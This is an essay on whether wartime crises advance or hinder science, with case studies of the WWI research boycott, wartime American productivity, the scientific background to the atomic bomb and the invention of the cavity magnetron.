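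I think this objection is right about money but weaker about people. A government can double a research budget in a year, but training experienced physicists takes much longer. In a short crisis, the physicists who work on radar mostly have to come from other areas of physics.

Some of the people who ran the British war effort thought that war held back much research. The historian David Edgerton quotes two of them in an article for Imperial College London. Sir Henry Tizard had championed radar since the 1930s, so he had little reason to belittle wartime science, but he said in 1948 that "on the whole the advance of knowledge is slowed". Sir William Stanier, a railway engineer who advised the Ministry of Production, thought that war stimulated a few fields and brought others almost to a halt, in some cases until long after the fighting ended.

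The diverted effort didn't always go to good projects either. In November 1939 Winston Churchill sketched a 100-ton machine that would dig trenches towards the German lines overnight, and he wanted 200 to 300 of them. France fell before they were ready, and only four were built, though Edgerton allows that they might have been decisive if the French front had held. A. V. Hill, a Nobel laureate who sat in Parliament, complained in 1942 that influential people were pushing "ill-considered inventions" against the best technical advice.

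### What happened to scientists after 1914

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger provide the best measurements of harm to research, though they study only one cause of it. The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and each lost access to the other's work. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and the boycott did not formally end until 1926.

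Iaria and colleagues first checked that the split affected what scientists read. In papers from 160 leading journals, the share of references citing recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before, so most of them were probably unaware of the new ones rather than refusing to cite them out of hostility.

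The main comparison covers the publications from 1905 to 1930 of 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. Their average output fell during the war and the boycott, but that could have many causes, including military service and war work. The study therefore compares scientists by how much their field, in their country, had relied before the war on the best foreign research, meaning papers in the most-cited 1%.

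American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research. About 32% of their references to top research were to the enemy camp, against 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that, after 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have had they been as self-sufficient as the biologists. For Italian physicists, who depended on foreign work even more, the implied reduction is 55%.

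Scientists in the fields that lost the most access also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. To measure the effect on technology, the study searches more than 2.5 million American patents from 1920 to 1979 for words that first appeared in the titles of scientific papers, such as "isotope". "Magnetron", for example, appeared 9,638 times. The scientists who lost access introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents.

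The results hold after excluding chemists, who did the most weapons work, and after adjusting for each country's war deaths. Scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, though by about half as much, and the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.14 for top 1% research). This may not be surprising, since journals from friendly countries also arrived late.

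This design removes any loss that hit all scientists equally, so it can't measure how much research was lost because scientists switched to war work. It does show that the loss of contact between scientists, a common side effect of war, seriously damages research. Other emergencies need not cut off that contact. A pandemic gives rival countries a reason to share results, and after 1918 scientists themselves chose to continue the boycott.

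### Nef's comparison of peaceful and warring countries

The historian John Nef made the broadest case in *War and Human Progress* (1950), which he wrote in response to the Second World War and the atomic bomb. According to Arthur Molella's obituary, *John U. Nef*, published by the Society for the History of Technology, Nef was disputing the established view that the greatest scientific and technological advances came under the pressure of war. One of his targets was the German economist Werner Sombart.

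*Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740* (Nef, 1944), an earlier article that drew on the same research, compares two centuries. From about 1540 to 1640, Britain was mostly at peace while much of the Continent fought, and British industry grew very quickly while French output barely changed. Over the next hundred years, Britain went through a civil war and fought more often, while wars on the Continent gradually became more limited. British growth slowed, French growth picked up, and the two rates converged.

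The comparison is clever because the two countries' experience of war changed in opposite directions. But the Dutch case weakens it, because Nef says Holland also developed very rapidly before 1640, and the Dutch were fighting Spain for most of that time. Nef also measures output rather than invention, and he warns that historians can easily exaggerate how much of Germany's collapse was due to the Thirty Years' War.

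The economic historian Joel Mokyr reached the same conclusion about technology in 1990, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013). He argued that Sweden, France and Prussia got few technical benefits from their expensive wars in the century before the Industrial Revolution, and that the wars of the time hindered the Industrial Revolution. Once the costs are included, he wrote, "there can be little doubt that the balance is negative".

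Ruttan gives a counterexample. James Watt needed iron parts bored accurately for his steam engines, and the only suitable machine in England belonged to John Wilkinson, who had invented it and bored cannon for a living. But one machine is little evidence of whether crises help research more than they hinder it.

### Did mobilisation make American industry less productive?

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the productivity of American factories fell during the Second World War. The United States should be a favourable case for wartime progress, since its factories escaped the bombing and produced weapons in enormous quantities.

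Field uses total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He calculates its growth as follows:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. It fell by about 9% over those seven years, whereas the earlier trend would have raised it by nearly a quarter. Manufacturers' capital grew by 6.75% a year over the same period, which should have added about 2% a year to output even without extra labour, but output per hour hardly grew.

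His explanation is that factories suddenly had to make unfamiliar products, managers hoarded scarce materials, and production often stopped and started. Workers did get better at building each bomber or tank, but most of what they learned applied only to that product, and the country soon stopped making most of these products.

Wartime output is very hard to measure. A B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was also three times as useful, bomber prices hadn't really risen. If it was only twice as useful, part of the extra cost was inflation, and counting each B-29 as three B-24s would exaggerate output. There was no ordinary market to settle the question, and government economists assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field's figures for the war itself are therefore less certain. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023)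 estimates that productivity fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

Alexander Field puts more weight on comparing 1941 with 1948, because he regards both as essentially peacetime years. By December 1941, the United States had spent only about 5% of what it would spend on defence from 1940 to the end of the war. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's argument. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff calls the book persuasive.

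In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, Field (2008) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) in the private economy outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. This is a good reason to doubt that the war made factories more efficient, but it is only indirect evidence about research. A laboratory could invent something important while bomber plants wasted labour, and the invention might not affect productivity until the 1960s. Someone who credits the war with new technology could point to the faster growth after 1948, but Field argues that most of the foundations for that growth were already in place in 1941.

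### Edgerton's doubts about "civilian" science

All these comparisons treat peacetime research as separate from war. Edgerton questions this in his article for Imperial College London. He points out that about 75% of aviation by value was military even in peacetime, that the navy was the main early customer for radio, and that military research establishments produced radar. He is arguing against the familiar story in which civilians invent aeroplanes and radio, and conservative generals eventually agree to use them.

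American aviation had similar support. Ruttan reports that a government aeronautics committee's research was already having a major effect on aircraft design by the mid-1920s, and that the committee tested and improved every American aeroplane and engine used in the Second World War. Most of its early advances suited both military and commercial aircraft.

This complicates the test of dating each idea. An idea from 1935 came before the war, but if an air ministry funded it out of fear of bombers, the expectation of war helped produce it. Conant may still be right that the time for basic research is before a crisis, but we can't assume that the research done then was civilian or unrelated to the coming crisis.

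On balance, Edgerton thinks war has probably held back the main civilian technologies. He adds that "we cannot really be certain", because the debate relies on assertions and anecdotes rather than carefully analysed evidence.

### Whether science caught up after 1945

Wartime interruptions can delay later discoveries even when scientists return to their old subjects, as they did in 1945. If a field stops for four years and then resumes at its old speed, every later discovery in it comes four years late. To catch up, the field has to move faster than before for a while.

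American science may well have done this. Research funding grew after the war, and patenting rose for decades in the fields where OSRD had been most active. Whether to credit the war depends on which peacetime we compare it with. Congress could have paid for more research in 1940 without a war, and the country would have had the extra science without the interruption. But Congress probably would not have done so, so the war looks better when compared with what was politically likely than with what was possible.

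In 1930, twelve years after the First World War ended and four years after the boycott did, the scientists who had relied most on the enemy's research had still not recovered relative to those who had relied on research from home. Recovery may have been faster after 1945 because there was much more money for research.

On the other hand, physicists in Germany made some of the greatest advances in quantum theory in the mid-1920s, when many international conferences still excluded them. A fall in the average scientist's output evidently doesn't rule out a revolution in one field. Moseley might have contributed to that revolution if he had lived, though other physicists may have made the discoveries he would have made a few years later.

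## The atomic bomb: how much was known before the programme began

Oppenheimer, Ruttan and Quiggin each drew a different conclusion from the example of nuclear energy. The table lists the main steps and marks each as peacetime science, wartime science or engineering.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron in Cambridge | Peacetime science |
| 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | Peacetime science |
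| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find evidence of fission in Berlin | Peacetime science |
| March–April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that fission releases neutrons | Peacetime science |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimate how little uranium-235 a bomb would need | Wartime science |
| Early 1941 | Scientists at Berkeley discover plutonium | Wartime science |
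| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first reactor, in Chicago | Mostly engineering |
| 1944 | Los Alamos physicists find that plutonium from reactors will not work in the simplest bomb design | Wartime science |
| July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb | Engineering |

The later labels are more debatable than the early ones. For example, the Chicago reactor produced a scientific result by proving that a chain reaction was possible. But Fermi had been confident since 1939 that it would work, and his team had to obtain purer graphite and uranium than anyone had needed before.

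### What physicists knew when the war began

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, had good reason to dismiss talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". The U.S. Department of Energy (2010) explains in a history of the Manhattan Project that physicists were then firing positively charged particles at nuclei, which are also positively charged and repel them. Only about one particle in a million hit, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

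Rutherford's remark bothered Szilard, who started looking for a way round the problem. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction could set off two more, then four, and so on. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, recounts that Szilard applied for a patent on this idea in 1934 without knowing which element would do it. He hoped beryllium would work, and later indium, but neither did. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later he heard about fission and cabled London to ignore his letter.

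Szilard had the right principle for five years but could not apply it, because nobody knew of a reaction that would make it work.

Nuclear fission was "totally unexpected", according to *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015). The theory of the time implied that a neutron could knock nothing bigger than a helium nucleus out of uranium. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anybody took notice. While looking for something else, Fermi's group ran an experiment that could have detected these fragments, but the aluminium foil around their uranium stopped the fragments before they reached the detector. Other groups apparently saw the signals and blamed their electronics.

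Frisch confirmed fission with an experiment of this kind in January 1939, and Pearson points out that it would have been no harder in 1935. Physicists had no reason to do it then, and a bigger research budget would not have given them one.

Progress was very fast after Hahn and Strassmann published. In February 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, published in *Nature*. By April, experimenters had estimated that each fission releases between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average (the correct figure is about 2.5). In September, the month the war began, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a detailed theory of fission.

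Most of the physics was in print by the time Germany invaded Poland, but most physicists still thought a bomb was impractical. Bohr had concluded in February 1939 that the observed fission came mainly from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and in April he told colleagues that separating enough of it was out of the question. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. Szilard was less doubtful, but even he thought in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to go by boat.

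### An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 77

Frisch and Peierls were refugees working at the University of Birmingham. Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if somebody had a large lump of pure uranium-235.

In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. As the lump gets bigger, its volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger share of the neutrons stay inside and split more nuclei. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls published a formula for it in the autumn of 1939 but put no numbers in, because physicists had only rough values for the quantities involved.

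With Frisch's guesses for those quantities, the formula gave a critical mass of about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms, some 77 times as much. Because the mass of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius, their radius was too small by a factor of a little over four. The error arose mainly because Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. Nobody had enough of the pure material to measure this.

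Physicists who have revisited Frisch and Peierls's calculation of the critical mass disagree about how bad it was. Pearson, in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024), calls the result a gross underestimate but thinks the guess behind it was not unreasonable at the time. Reed, in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), judges the analysis "fundamentally sound". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is the harshest, concluding that the two men made two physically wrong assumptions. They ignored the fact that neutrons often bounce off nuclei without splitting them, and they used a value for fission twenty times larger than the one known in 1940.

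Even on the harshest assessment, the error barely affected the conclusion. Before the memorandum, people had thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. An aircraft can carry 46 kilograms about as easily as 600 grams, and a rich country can hope to produce either. Later estimates were also more accurate. The MAUD committee, which the British government set up to examine the memorandum, settled on 10 kilograms in 1941, and an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms that November.

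The error did understate the work ahead, since a factory would have to produce 77 times as much material as estimated. The mistake may have helped the project, because a correct figure in early 1940 might have persuaded fewer people that a bomb could be ready during the war.

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, underestimated the explosion, putting it at the equivalent of 1,000 tons of dynamite. Reed calls this estimate very conservative.

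The Frisch–Peierls memorandum began the British work that, according to Szilard, supplied the conclusion the Americans had missed. It used a published formula, and Bohr had already singled out uranium-235 in print, but until someone applied the formula to that isotope, governments had no good reason to build factories to separate it. The memorandum is probably the best example in this history of a wartime idea that added fairly little to physics but had very large effects.

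### Why separation was so expensive

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. The two are isotopes, meaning forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. They behave identically in chemical reactions, so chemical methods couldn't separate them. Any separation had to rely on the difference in their masses, which is little more than 1%.

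In 1942 about 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore were stored on Staten Island in New York, far more than the project expected to need through mid-1944. The expensive part was separating out the one uranium atom in 140 that was useful. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a single 1940 laboratory instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. At that rate, 46 kilograms would have taken more than a billion years. Compton's committee estimated in November 1941 that separating enough would cost $50 to $100 million, whereas OSRD spent about $19 million on all its fission research before the Army took over.

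The five production methods that the government was paying for by May 1942 worked as follows:

- The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium in the form of a gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. The process has to be repeated a great many times.
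- The centrifuge spins the gas, so that the heavier molecules drift outwards.
- A graphite pile, an early kind of reactor, turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it.
- A heavy-water pile does the same, but uses heavy water instead of graphite to slow the neutrons down.

Some accounts, including the Department of Energy's, count four methods because they treat the two piles as one. The reviewers recommended on 23 May that the government pursue all of them.

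According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the scientists' executive committee briefly considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, in the autumn of 1942, but Conant talked its members out of it. Atomic Archive also records that on 12 November the committee in charge of the Army's programme cancelled the centrifuge and moved gaseous diffusion, the pile and the electromagnetic method straight to full scale without pilot plants. Gross and Sampat, however, date the end of the centrifuge to the following spring, and say that the heavy-water pile was dropped soon afterwards, leaving three methods.

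The committee decided in November to make plutonium in full-scale reactors, before anyone had run a reactor of any size. Twenty days later, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

The principle behind each method was known by early 1941, which closely fits Conant's view of wartime research. But knowing the principles did little to show which methods would work. The MAUD committee, which included some of the best physicists in Britain, had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and plutonium. The Americans later used plutonium in the July 1945 test and in the bomb they dropped on Nagasaki.

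### Plutonium and the surprise of 1944

Plutonium is the most obvious example of a wartime discovery. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson identified element 93, neptunium, in 1940, and Glenn Seaborg identified element 94, plutonium, in February 1941. By May, Seaborg had shown that plutonium was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. This opened a route to a bomb that did not require separating isotopes. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, the remaining tasks were to show that a pile could produce plutonium and that chemists could extract it in usable quantities.

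It is much less clear that the war caused the discovery of plutonium. Fermi had been trying to make elements heavier than uranium since 1934, and Emilio Segrè had looked for element 93 in 1939. Most American work on fission in 1939 and 1940 took place in university laboratories with money from private foundations. Berkeley had the best equipment in the world for this research and would very likely have found plutonium at about the same time even if Europe had been at peace. The war affected what happened next, because Lawrence could use the finding to press Washington for money.

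The discovery of 1944 is different, because it came directly from the bomb programme. The first reactors to make plutonium in any quantity also made a second isotope of it, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Los Alamos physicists found that in the simplest bomb design these neutrons would set off the chain reaction too early and waste most of the material. The laboratory had to give up that design for plutonium and reorganise around a much more difficult one, which it tested in July 1945.

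Nobody could have measured the spontaneous fission rate of reactor-made plutonium in 1939, since there were no reactors. But Reed notes that Frisch and Peierls had already mentioned the risk that spontaneous fission would set a bomb off prematurely. In 1944, physicists found out how serious this known problem was in plutonium, and then had to solve it. Peacetime researchers would have found the same thing once they had a reactor and a reason to look.

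A stronger reason to doubt that these discoveries refute Conant's position is that the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima needed neither plutonium nor the new design. If Seaborg had found nothing in 1941, the Americans would probably have had fewer bombs in 1945, but they would still have had a way to make one. The only wartime idea the Hiroshima bomb clearly depended on was the one in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

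### The doubters of 1940 and 1941

Many experts said the bomb was not nearly within reach, which is a reason to doubt that it was. Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser on air defence, didn't believe anyone could make one, and neither did Churchill's friend Frederick Lindemann, though the two men usually disagreed.

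The US government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000. When the National Defense Research Committee paid for its first fission contracts later that year, at least two of its members questioned the decision, according to Gross and Sampat. They thought atomic power might drive ships one day, but "not for many years to come". They also worried that the work would take first-rate physicists away from other projects that needed them, which is a small-scale version of the diversion argument.

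Compton's first review, in May 1941, supported more funding but predicted a bomb only at some indefinite date, certainly not before 1945, which turned out to be right. It discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, which would not produce much of an explosion. Bush became convinced only after he saw the MAUD committee's draft report in July, which said that purified uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

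The doubts of Tizard, Lindemann and the committee members were mainly about how long the work would take and whether it would matter in the war, so they are weak evidence about whether a principle was missing. But there was also a real gap in the physics. Until someone had enriched samples of uranium-235, nobody could check by experiment that it would sustain a fast chain reaction. The MAUD committee was relying on theory, and specialists who called the bomb unproven in 1940 were correct.

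### When did the programme begin?

How much was known before the whole programme began depends on the start date chosen, as it does for plutonium. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name, in August 1942. By then, every scientific step in the table except the 1944 finding had happened, so Oppenheimer could fairly say that his laboratory had not started from a new idea.

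If we count from September 1939 instead, much of the science, including the memorandum, was done in the first three years of the war, and the last three were spent mostly on building factories and solving one serious unexpected problem. The two positions disagree partly about whether those first three years count as part of the crisis.

If the war had come in 1930, no budget would have produced a bomb, because the neutron was not discovered until 1932 and fission not until 1938. Levin and Maas make the same point with an example set in 1932. This is the best evidence for the view that what a crisis can produce depends on what scientists already know.

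The timing was also partly luck. Segrè and another member of Fermi's group have each suggested that someone could have discovered fission as early as 1935. Pearson thinks a discovery even two years earlier might well have led to nuclear weapons earlier in the war, though he allows that fear of them might have prevented the war.

Ruttan's doubt that a peacetime government would have paid for all this is also reasonable, but it concerns funding rather than how much was already known. The physics of 1939 and 1940 made a bomb possible, and fear of Germany explains why the Americans had one by 1945. Nobody knows how long it would have taken without that fear. The first Soviet test, in 1949, is a poor guide because by then everyone knew that a bomb would work.

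### Why Germany did not build one

German scientists were well placed to be first. Hahn and Strassmann worked in Berlin, and the German authorities reacted to the news about neutrons within days. In April 1939 the education ministry held a conference on fission, which led to a ban on exporting uranium compounds. Badash and colleagues note that by the outbreak of war, Germany was the only great power with a military office devoted solely to the military uses of fission. The Americans had no comparable office, and for years they believed they were behind.

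Yet according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the Germans were "little nearer" to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Their scientists continued to study fission, but the government never agreed on a coherent strategy for using the work. Anyone who could read a physics journal had access to the papers of 1939, but only one country used them to build a weapon during the war.

This is good evidence that shared knowledge was not enough, but after 1940 it was not fully shared. Frisch and Peierls urged the British government to keep their memorandum secret in case nobody in Germany had thought of the idea, and Bush stopped American scientists from publishing on uranium. The Germans therefore had to work out for themselves what the British learned from the memorandum and the Americans from Berkeley's measurements, and perhaps they failed because they lacked an idea rather than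 factories.

Britain is a better comparison in this respect. The British had the memorandum, the MAUD report and a lead in research on gaseous diffusion, so in 1941 they had every idea the Americans had. But they couldn't afford a full programme while fighting for survival, and sent their scientists to work on the American one.

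## Radar and the cavity magnetron: a new invention inside a known technology

Radar was much closer to finished than the atomic bomb when the war began. A radar set sends out radio waves, usually in short pulses, and detects the echoes from ships or aircraft. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay between a pulse and its echo gives the distance. An echo from 150 miles (240 kilometres) away returns after about 1.6 thousandths of a second.

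The idea of radar dates back to at least 1904, when the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a radio ship detector. In the 1930s engineers in several countries developed similar devices, often without knowing of each other's work. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) describes German naval trials in 1933, an American experiment on ships entering New York Bay in 1934 and Dutch trials in 1936. In mid-1935 a French team tested an obstacle detector on the liner *Normandie*.

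Britain's work on radar began on 26 February 1935 (University of Edinburgh slides, 2024), when Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins detected a bomber by the waves it reflected from a BBC transmitter at Daventry. Redhead (2001) writes in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* that by 1939 Britain had a chain of stations along its south and east coasts that could detect high-flying aircraft up to about 150 miles away. These stations used waves 10 to 13 metres long.

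### Why the wavelength had to be ten centimetres

The British coastal stations needed masts about 100 metres tall, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original cavity magnetron*. An aircraft hunting bombers at night had to carry its own radar, with a small antenna. How narrow a beam an antenna can form depends on its size compared with the wavelength. A common rule of thumb is:

beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

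A dish 0.75 metres across fits in the nose of an aircraft. Early airborne sets used waves of about 1.5 metres, for which the rule gives this dish a beam 140 degrees wide, too wide to be useful. A 10-centimetre wave gives a beam of about 9 degrees. Getting the same beam from a 1.5-metre wave would take a dish more than 11 metres across.

A wide beam also hits the ground, and the strong echo from directly below hides weaker echoes from anything further away. Airborne sets on these longer waves could therefore detect only targets closer than the aircraft's altitude. A fighter at 3,000 metres could not find a bomber 4,000 metres ahead.

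The obstacle was producing enough power at short wavelengths. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling a radar's range takes sixteen times the power. Electrons in ordinary radio valves took too long to cross between electrodes for a 10-centimetre wave, which completes a cycle in about a third of a billionth of a second. The klystron, a new American valve, worked at short wavelengths by firing a beam of electrons through hollow copper chambers, but the beam had to be narrow, which made it hard to put much power into it.

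Mark Oliphant, who led physics at the University of Birmingham and worked on radar for the British Admiralty, wanted a source that produced one kilowatt at a wavelength of ten centimetres.

### The valve that Randall and Boot made

Most of Oliphant's team tried to improve the klystron. Mike Diprose, in the Defence Electronics History Society's *Transmission Lines* (2017), collects what John Randall and Harry Boot later wrote about their part. In the summer of 1939, Randall and Boot were among the university physicists the government sent to coastal stations to learn about radar. When they got back, their colleagues had already taken the more interesting jobs, and the two men spent several weeks finding out that an older kind of valve would not work as a detector.

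In November Randall and Boot turned to the magnetron, "at the risk of incurring some unpopularity from our fellow workers". A magnetron is a valve in which a magnet bends the electrons' paths. Its electrons come off a central rod in all directions, so it doesn't need a narrow beam. Existing types gave very little power at 10 centimetres, and they thought the klystron's copper chambers might solve that.

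The shape came from nineteenth-century physics. That July, Randall had bought a translation of Heinrich Hertz's papers in a bookshop in Aberystwyth. Hertz had detected radio waves with a wire loop that had a small gap. Extending such a loop along its axis gives a cylinder with a slot down one side, which a workshop can make by drilling and slotting a copper block. Randall and Boot arranged six of these cylindrical cavities around a central hole. They knew of a 1902 calculation that Hertz's loop resonates at a wavelength 7.94 times its diameter, so they made the cavities 12 millimetres across, which should give a wavelength of about 9.5 centimetres.

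The valve works roughly as follows:

1. A heated rod in the central hole, the cathode, gives off electrons, and a high voltage pulls them outwards towards the copper.
2. A magnetic field along the rod bends their paths, so they circle around it and sweep past the slots.
3. This sets off electrical oscillations in the cavities, a little like blowing across the necks of bottles.
4. The oscillations speed up some electrons and slow down others, which gathers them into rotating bunches that keep feeding energy to the cavities.
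5. A wire loop in one cavity carries the power out.

Randall and Boot first switched on their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940, with sealing wax holding the joints and a pump maintaining the vacuum. It operated at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. Most accounts put the output at about 400 watts, but Eric Megaw, a magnetron specialist at Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), recorded only about 150 watts when he learned of the valve a few weeks later.

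Megaw turned the cavity magnetron into a device that a factory could make and an aircraft could carry. He drew on the work of Henri Gutton, a French engineer who had coated the cathodes of his own magnetrons with oxide. Gutton's colleague Maurice Ponte brought two of these magnetrons to GEC in May 1940, just before the German army broke through in France. The British did not tell Ponte about the cavities, but they used the coating. Blanchard and colleagues report that the combined design reached 15 kilowatts that summer, and that the output at 10 centimetres rose to 100 kilowatts in September and one megawatt in May 1941.

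The increase is somewhat less dramatic than it looks, because the first figure is for continuous power and the later ones are for short pulses. A valve can give far more power for a millionth of a second than it can continuously. A similar Japanese valve went from about 400 watts to 6 kilowatts when engineers pulsed it.

The new radar had its first flight trials in March 1941, about 16 months after Randall and Boot had the idea. Irvin Stewart of OSRD thought it normally took several years to get from an idea through trials and into battle.

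### Who had the idea first

Randall and Boot were not the first to put cavities in a magnetron.

| Date | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Arthur Samuel, Bell Laboratories, United States | Patent application for two- and four-cavity designs |
| 1935 | Hans Hollmann, Germany | Patent application for a four-cavity design |
| 1937 | Alekseev and Malyarov, Leningrad | Working four-cavity valve, about 300 watts at 9 centimetres |
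| April 1939 | Shigeru Nakajima and colleagues, Japan | Working eight-cavity valve, about 500 watts at 10 centimetres |
| February 1940 | Randall and Boot, Birmingham | Working six-cavity valve, about 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres |

If inventing something means building the first working device, the Soviets invented the cavity magnetron in the 1930s. The Japanese valve also predated the British one and was slightly more powerful. Nakajima, who developed the Japanese valve, saw the British one in a London museum in 1953 and at first could not tell it from his own.

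Among the earlier valves, Samuel's had no good way of getting the power out, and the Soviet engineers could not raise the power of theirs without burning out the cathode. Diprose also points to the market. Radio companies wanted valves for communication that could be tuned over a wide range of wavelengths at an efficiency of around 50%. A valve that worked at one wavelength with an efficiency of 10 to 15% looked like a poor product, but it was fine for radar, since a radar set can stay on one wavelength.

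This fits Nathan Rosenberg's argument that an urgent shortage guides where inventors look. But the navy was paying for the work in Japan too, and the country had been at war with China since 1937. Japanese engineers had a good valve and wanted short waves for detecting ships and aircraft. The valve was so useful because its waves could be pulsed, but apparently the engineers didn't think of this until a delegation visited Germany in May 1941 and heard about British radar.

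Engineers at Telefunken, the leading German radio company, also knew the cavity principle from Soviet work, according to a German report from 1943. The British magnetron still surprised the Germans when they obtained one.

### Was it a crisis invention?

Judged by when its ideas first appeared, the cavity magnetron was not a wartime invention, because every essential idea existed somewhere before September 1939. But Britain could only deploy ideas that somebody in Britain knew about.

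Blanchard and colleagues think Randall and Boot were totally unaware of the earlier cavity magnetrons. This is probably right about the Soviet one, since the journal that published it received the manuscript two months after the Birmingham valve first ran. The Japanese navy kept its work secret. It is less clear whether they knew of Hollmann's design, because the United States had granted him a patent in 1938 that anyone could read, and Randall later wrote that he and Boot were "well aware" of changes in magnetron construction in Germany. Diprose suspects that Megaw briefed them before they started, but says he is reading between the lines. There is no direct evidence that Randall or Boot had seen a cavity design.

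If Randall and Boot worked out the cavity magnetron for themselves, as seems likely, a wartime project took about three months to produce an invention that was new to the country that needed it. The war had a lot to do with this. Randall and Boot said their laboratory had no real interest in microwaves until the summer of 1939. According to the IET's *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*, the Birmingham team was given the job of making a 10-centimetre generator soon after the war broke out.

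It is harder to say how long Britain would have waited without them. Randall nearly went to Bristol instead of Birmingham in 1937, and Diprose thinks the device would probably have taken much longer to appear if he had, though he calls this conjecture. The record suggests a shorter delay, at least in wartime. In March 1940, before he knew about the Birmingham valve, Megaw was designing a different magnetron for airborne radar, with an expected output of about half a kilowatt at 10 centimetres. By late 1939 Gutton's best valve gave a kilowatt at 16 centimetres, which would produce a beam about 15 degrees wide from a 0.75-metre dish. Britain might have had a usable but worse airborne radar within a year or so.

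Without any war, the wait could have been much longer. Engineers had been building cavity magnetrons since 1936, and nobody had found a large use for them.

### The Tizard mission and the Radiation Laboratory

By the summer of 1940 Britain had the best magnetron in the world but too few factories. Henry Tizard persuaded the government to give its technical secrets to the still-neutral United States, hoping American industry would develop and manufacture them. That autumn his mission carried a magnetron across the Atlantic in a black tin trunk (Brittain, 1985, *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*). The British had hesitated to disclose the design in case German intelligence got hold of it.

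The Americans already had a committee studying microwave radar, under the financier and physicist Alfred Loomis, but no valve powerful enough to make it work. The mission gave them the magnetron, which produced about 10 kilowatts, and demonstrated it in October 1940 at Bell Laboratories, where Samuel had been working when he applied for his patent six years earlier. Bell supplied working copies by November.

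The committee voted in October to set up what became known as the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Research began there on 10 November, months before the contract was final. Gross and Sampat report that the laboratory started with perhaps 20 scientists and employed more than 4,000 people at its peak. By January 1941 its researchers were tracking aircraft over Boston from the roof. For about two years they worked mainly on advancing microwave technology. From 1943 the laboratory shifted towards engineering and production, and sent staff to work with manufacturers.

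OSRD supported research on more than 100 radar systems, and by 1945 the US military had bought over $3 billion of radar equipment, more than five times what OSRD spent on all research and development. Estimates of how many magnetrons the Allies made vary widely. The IEEE, an engineering association, gives about 250,000 for Allied radar, while the Imperial War Museums put British, American and Canadian production at well over a million.

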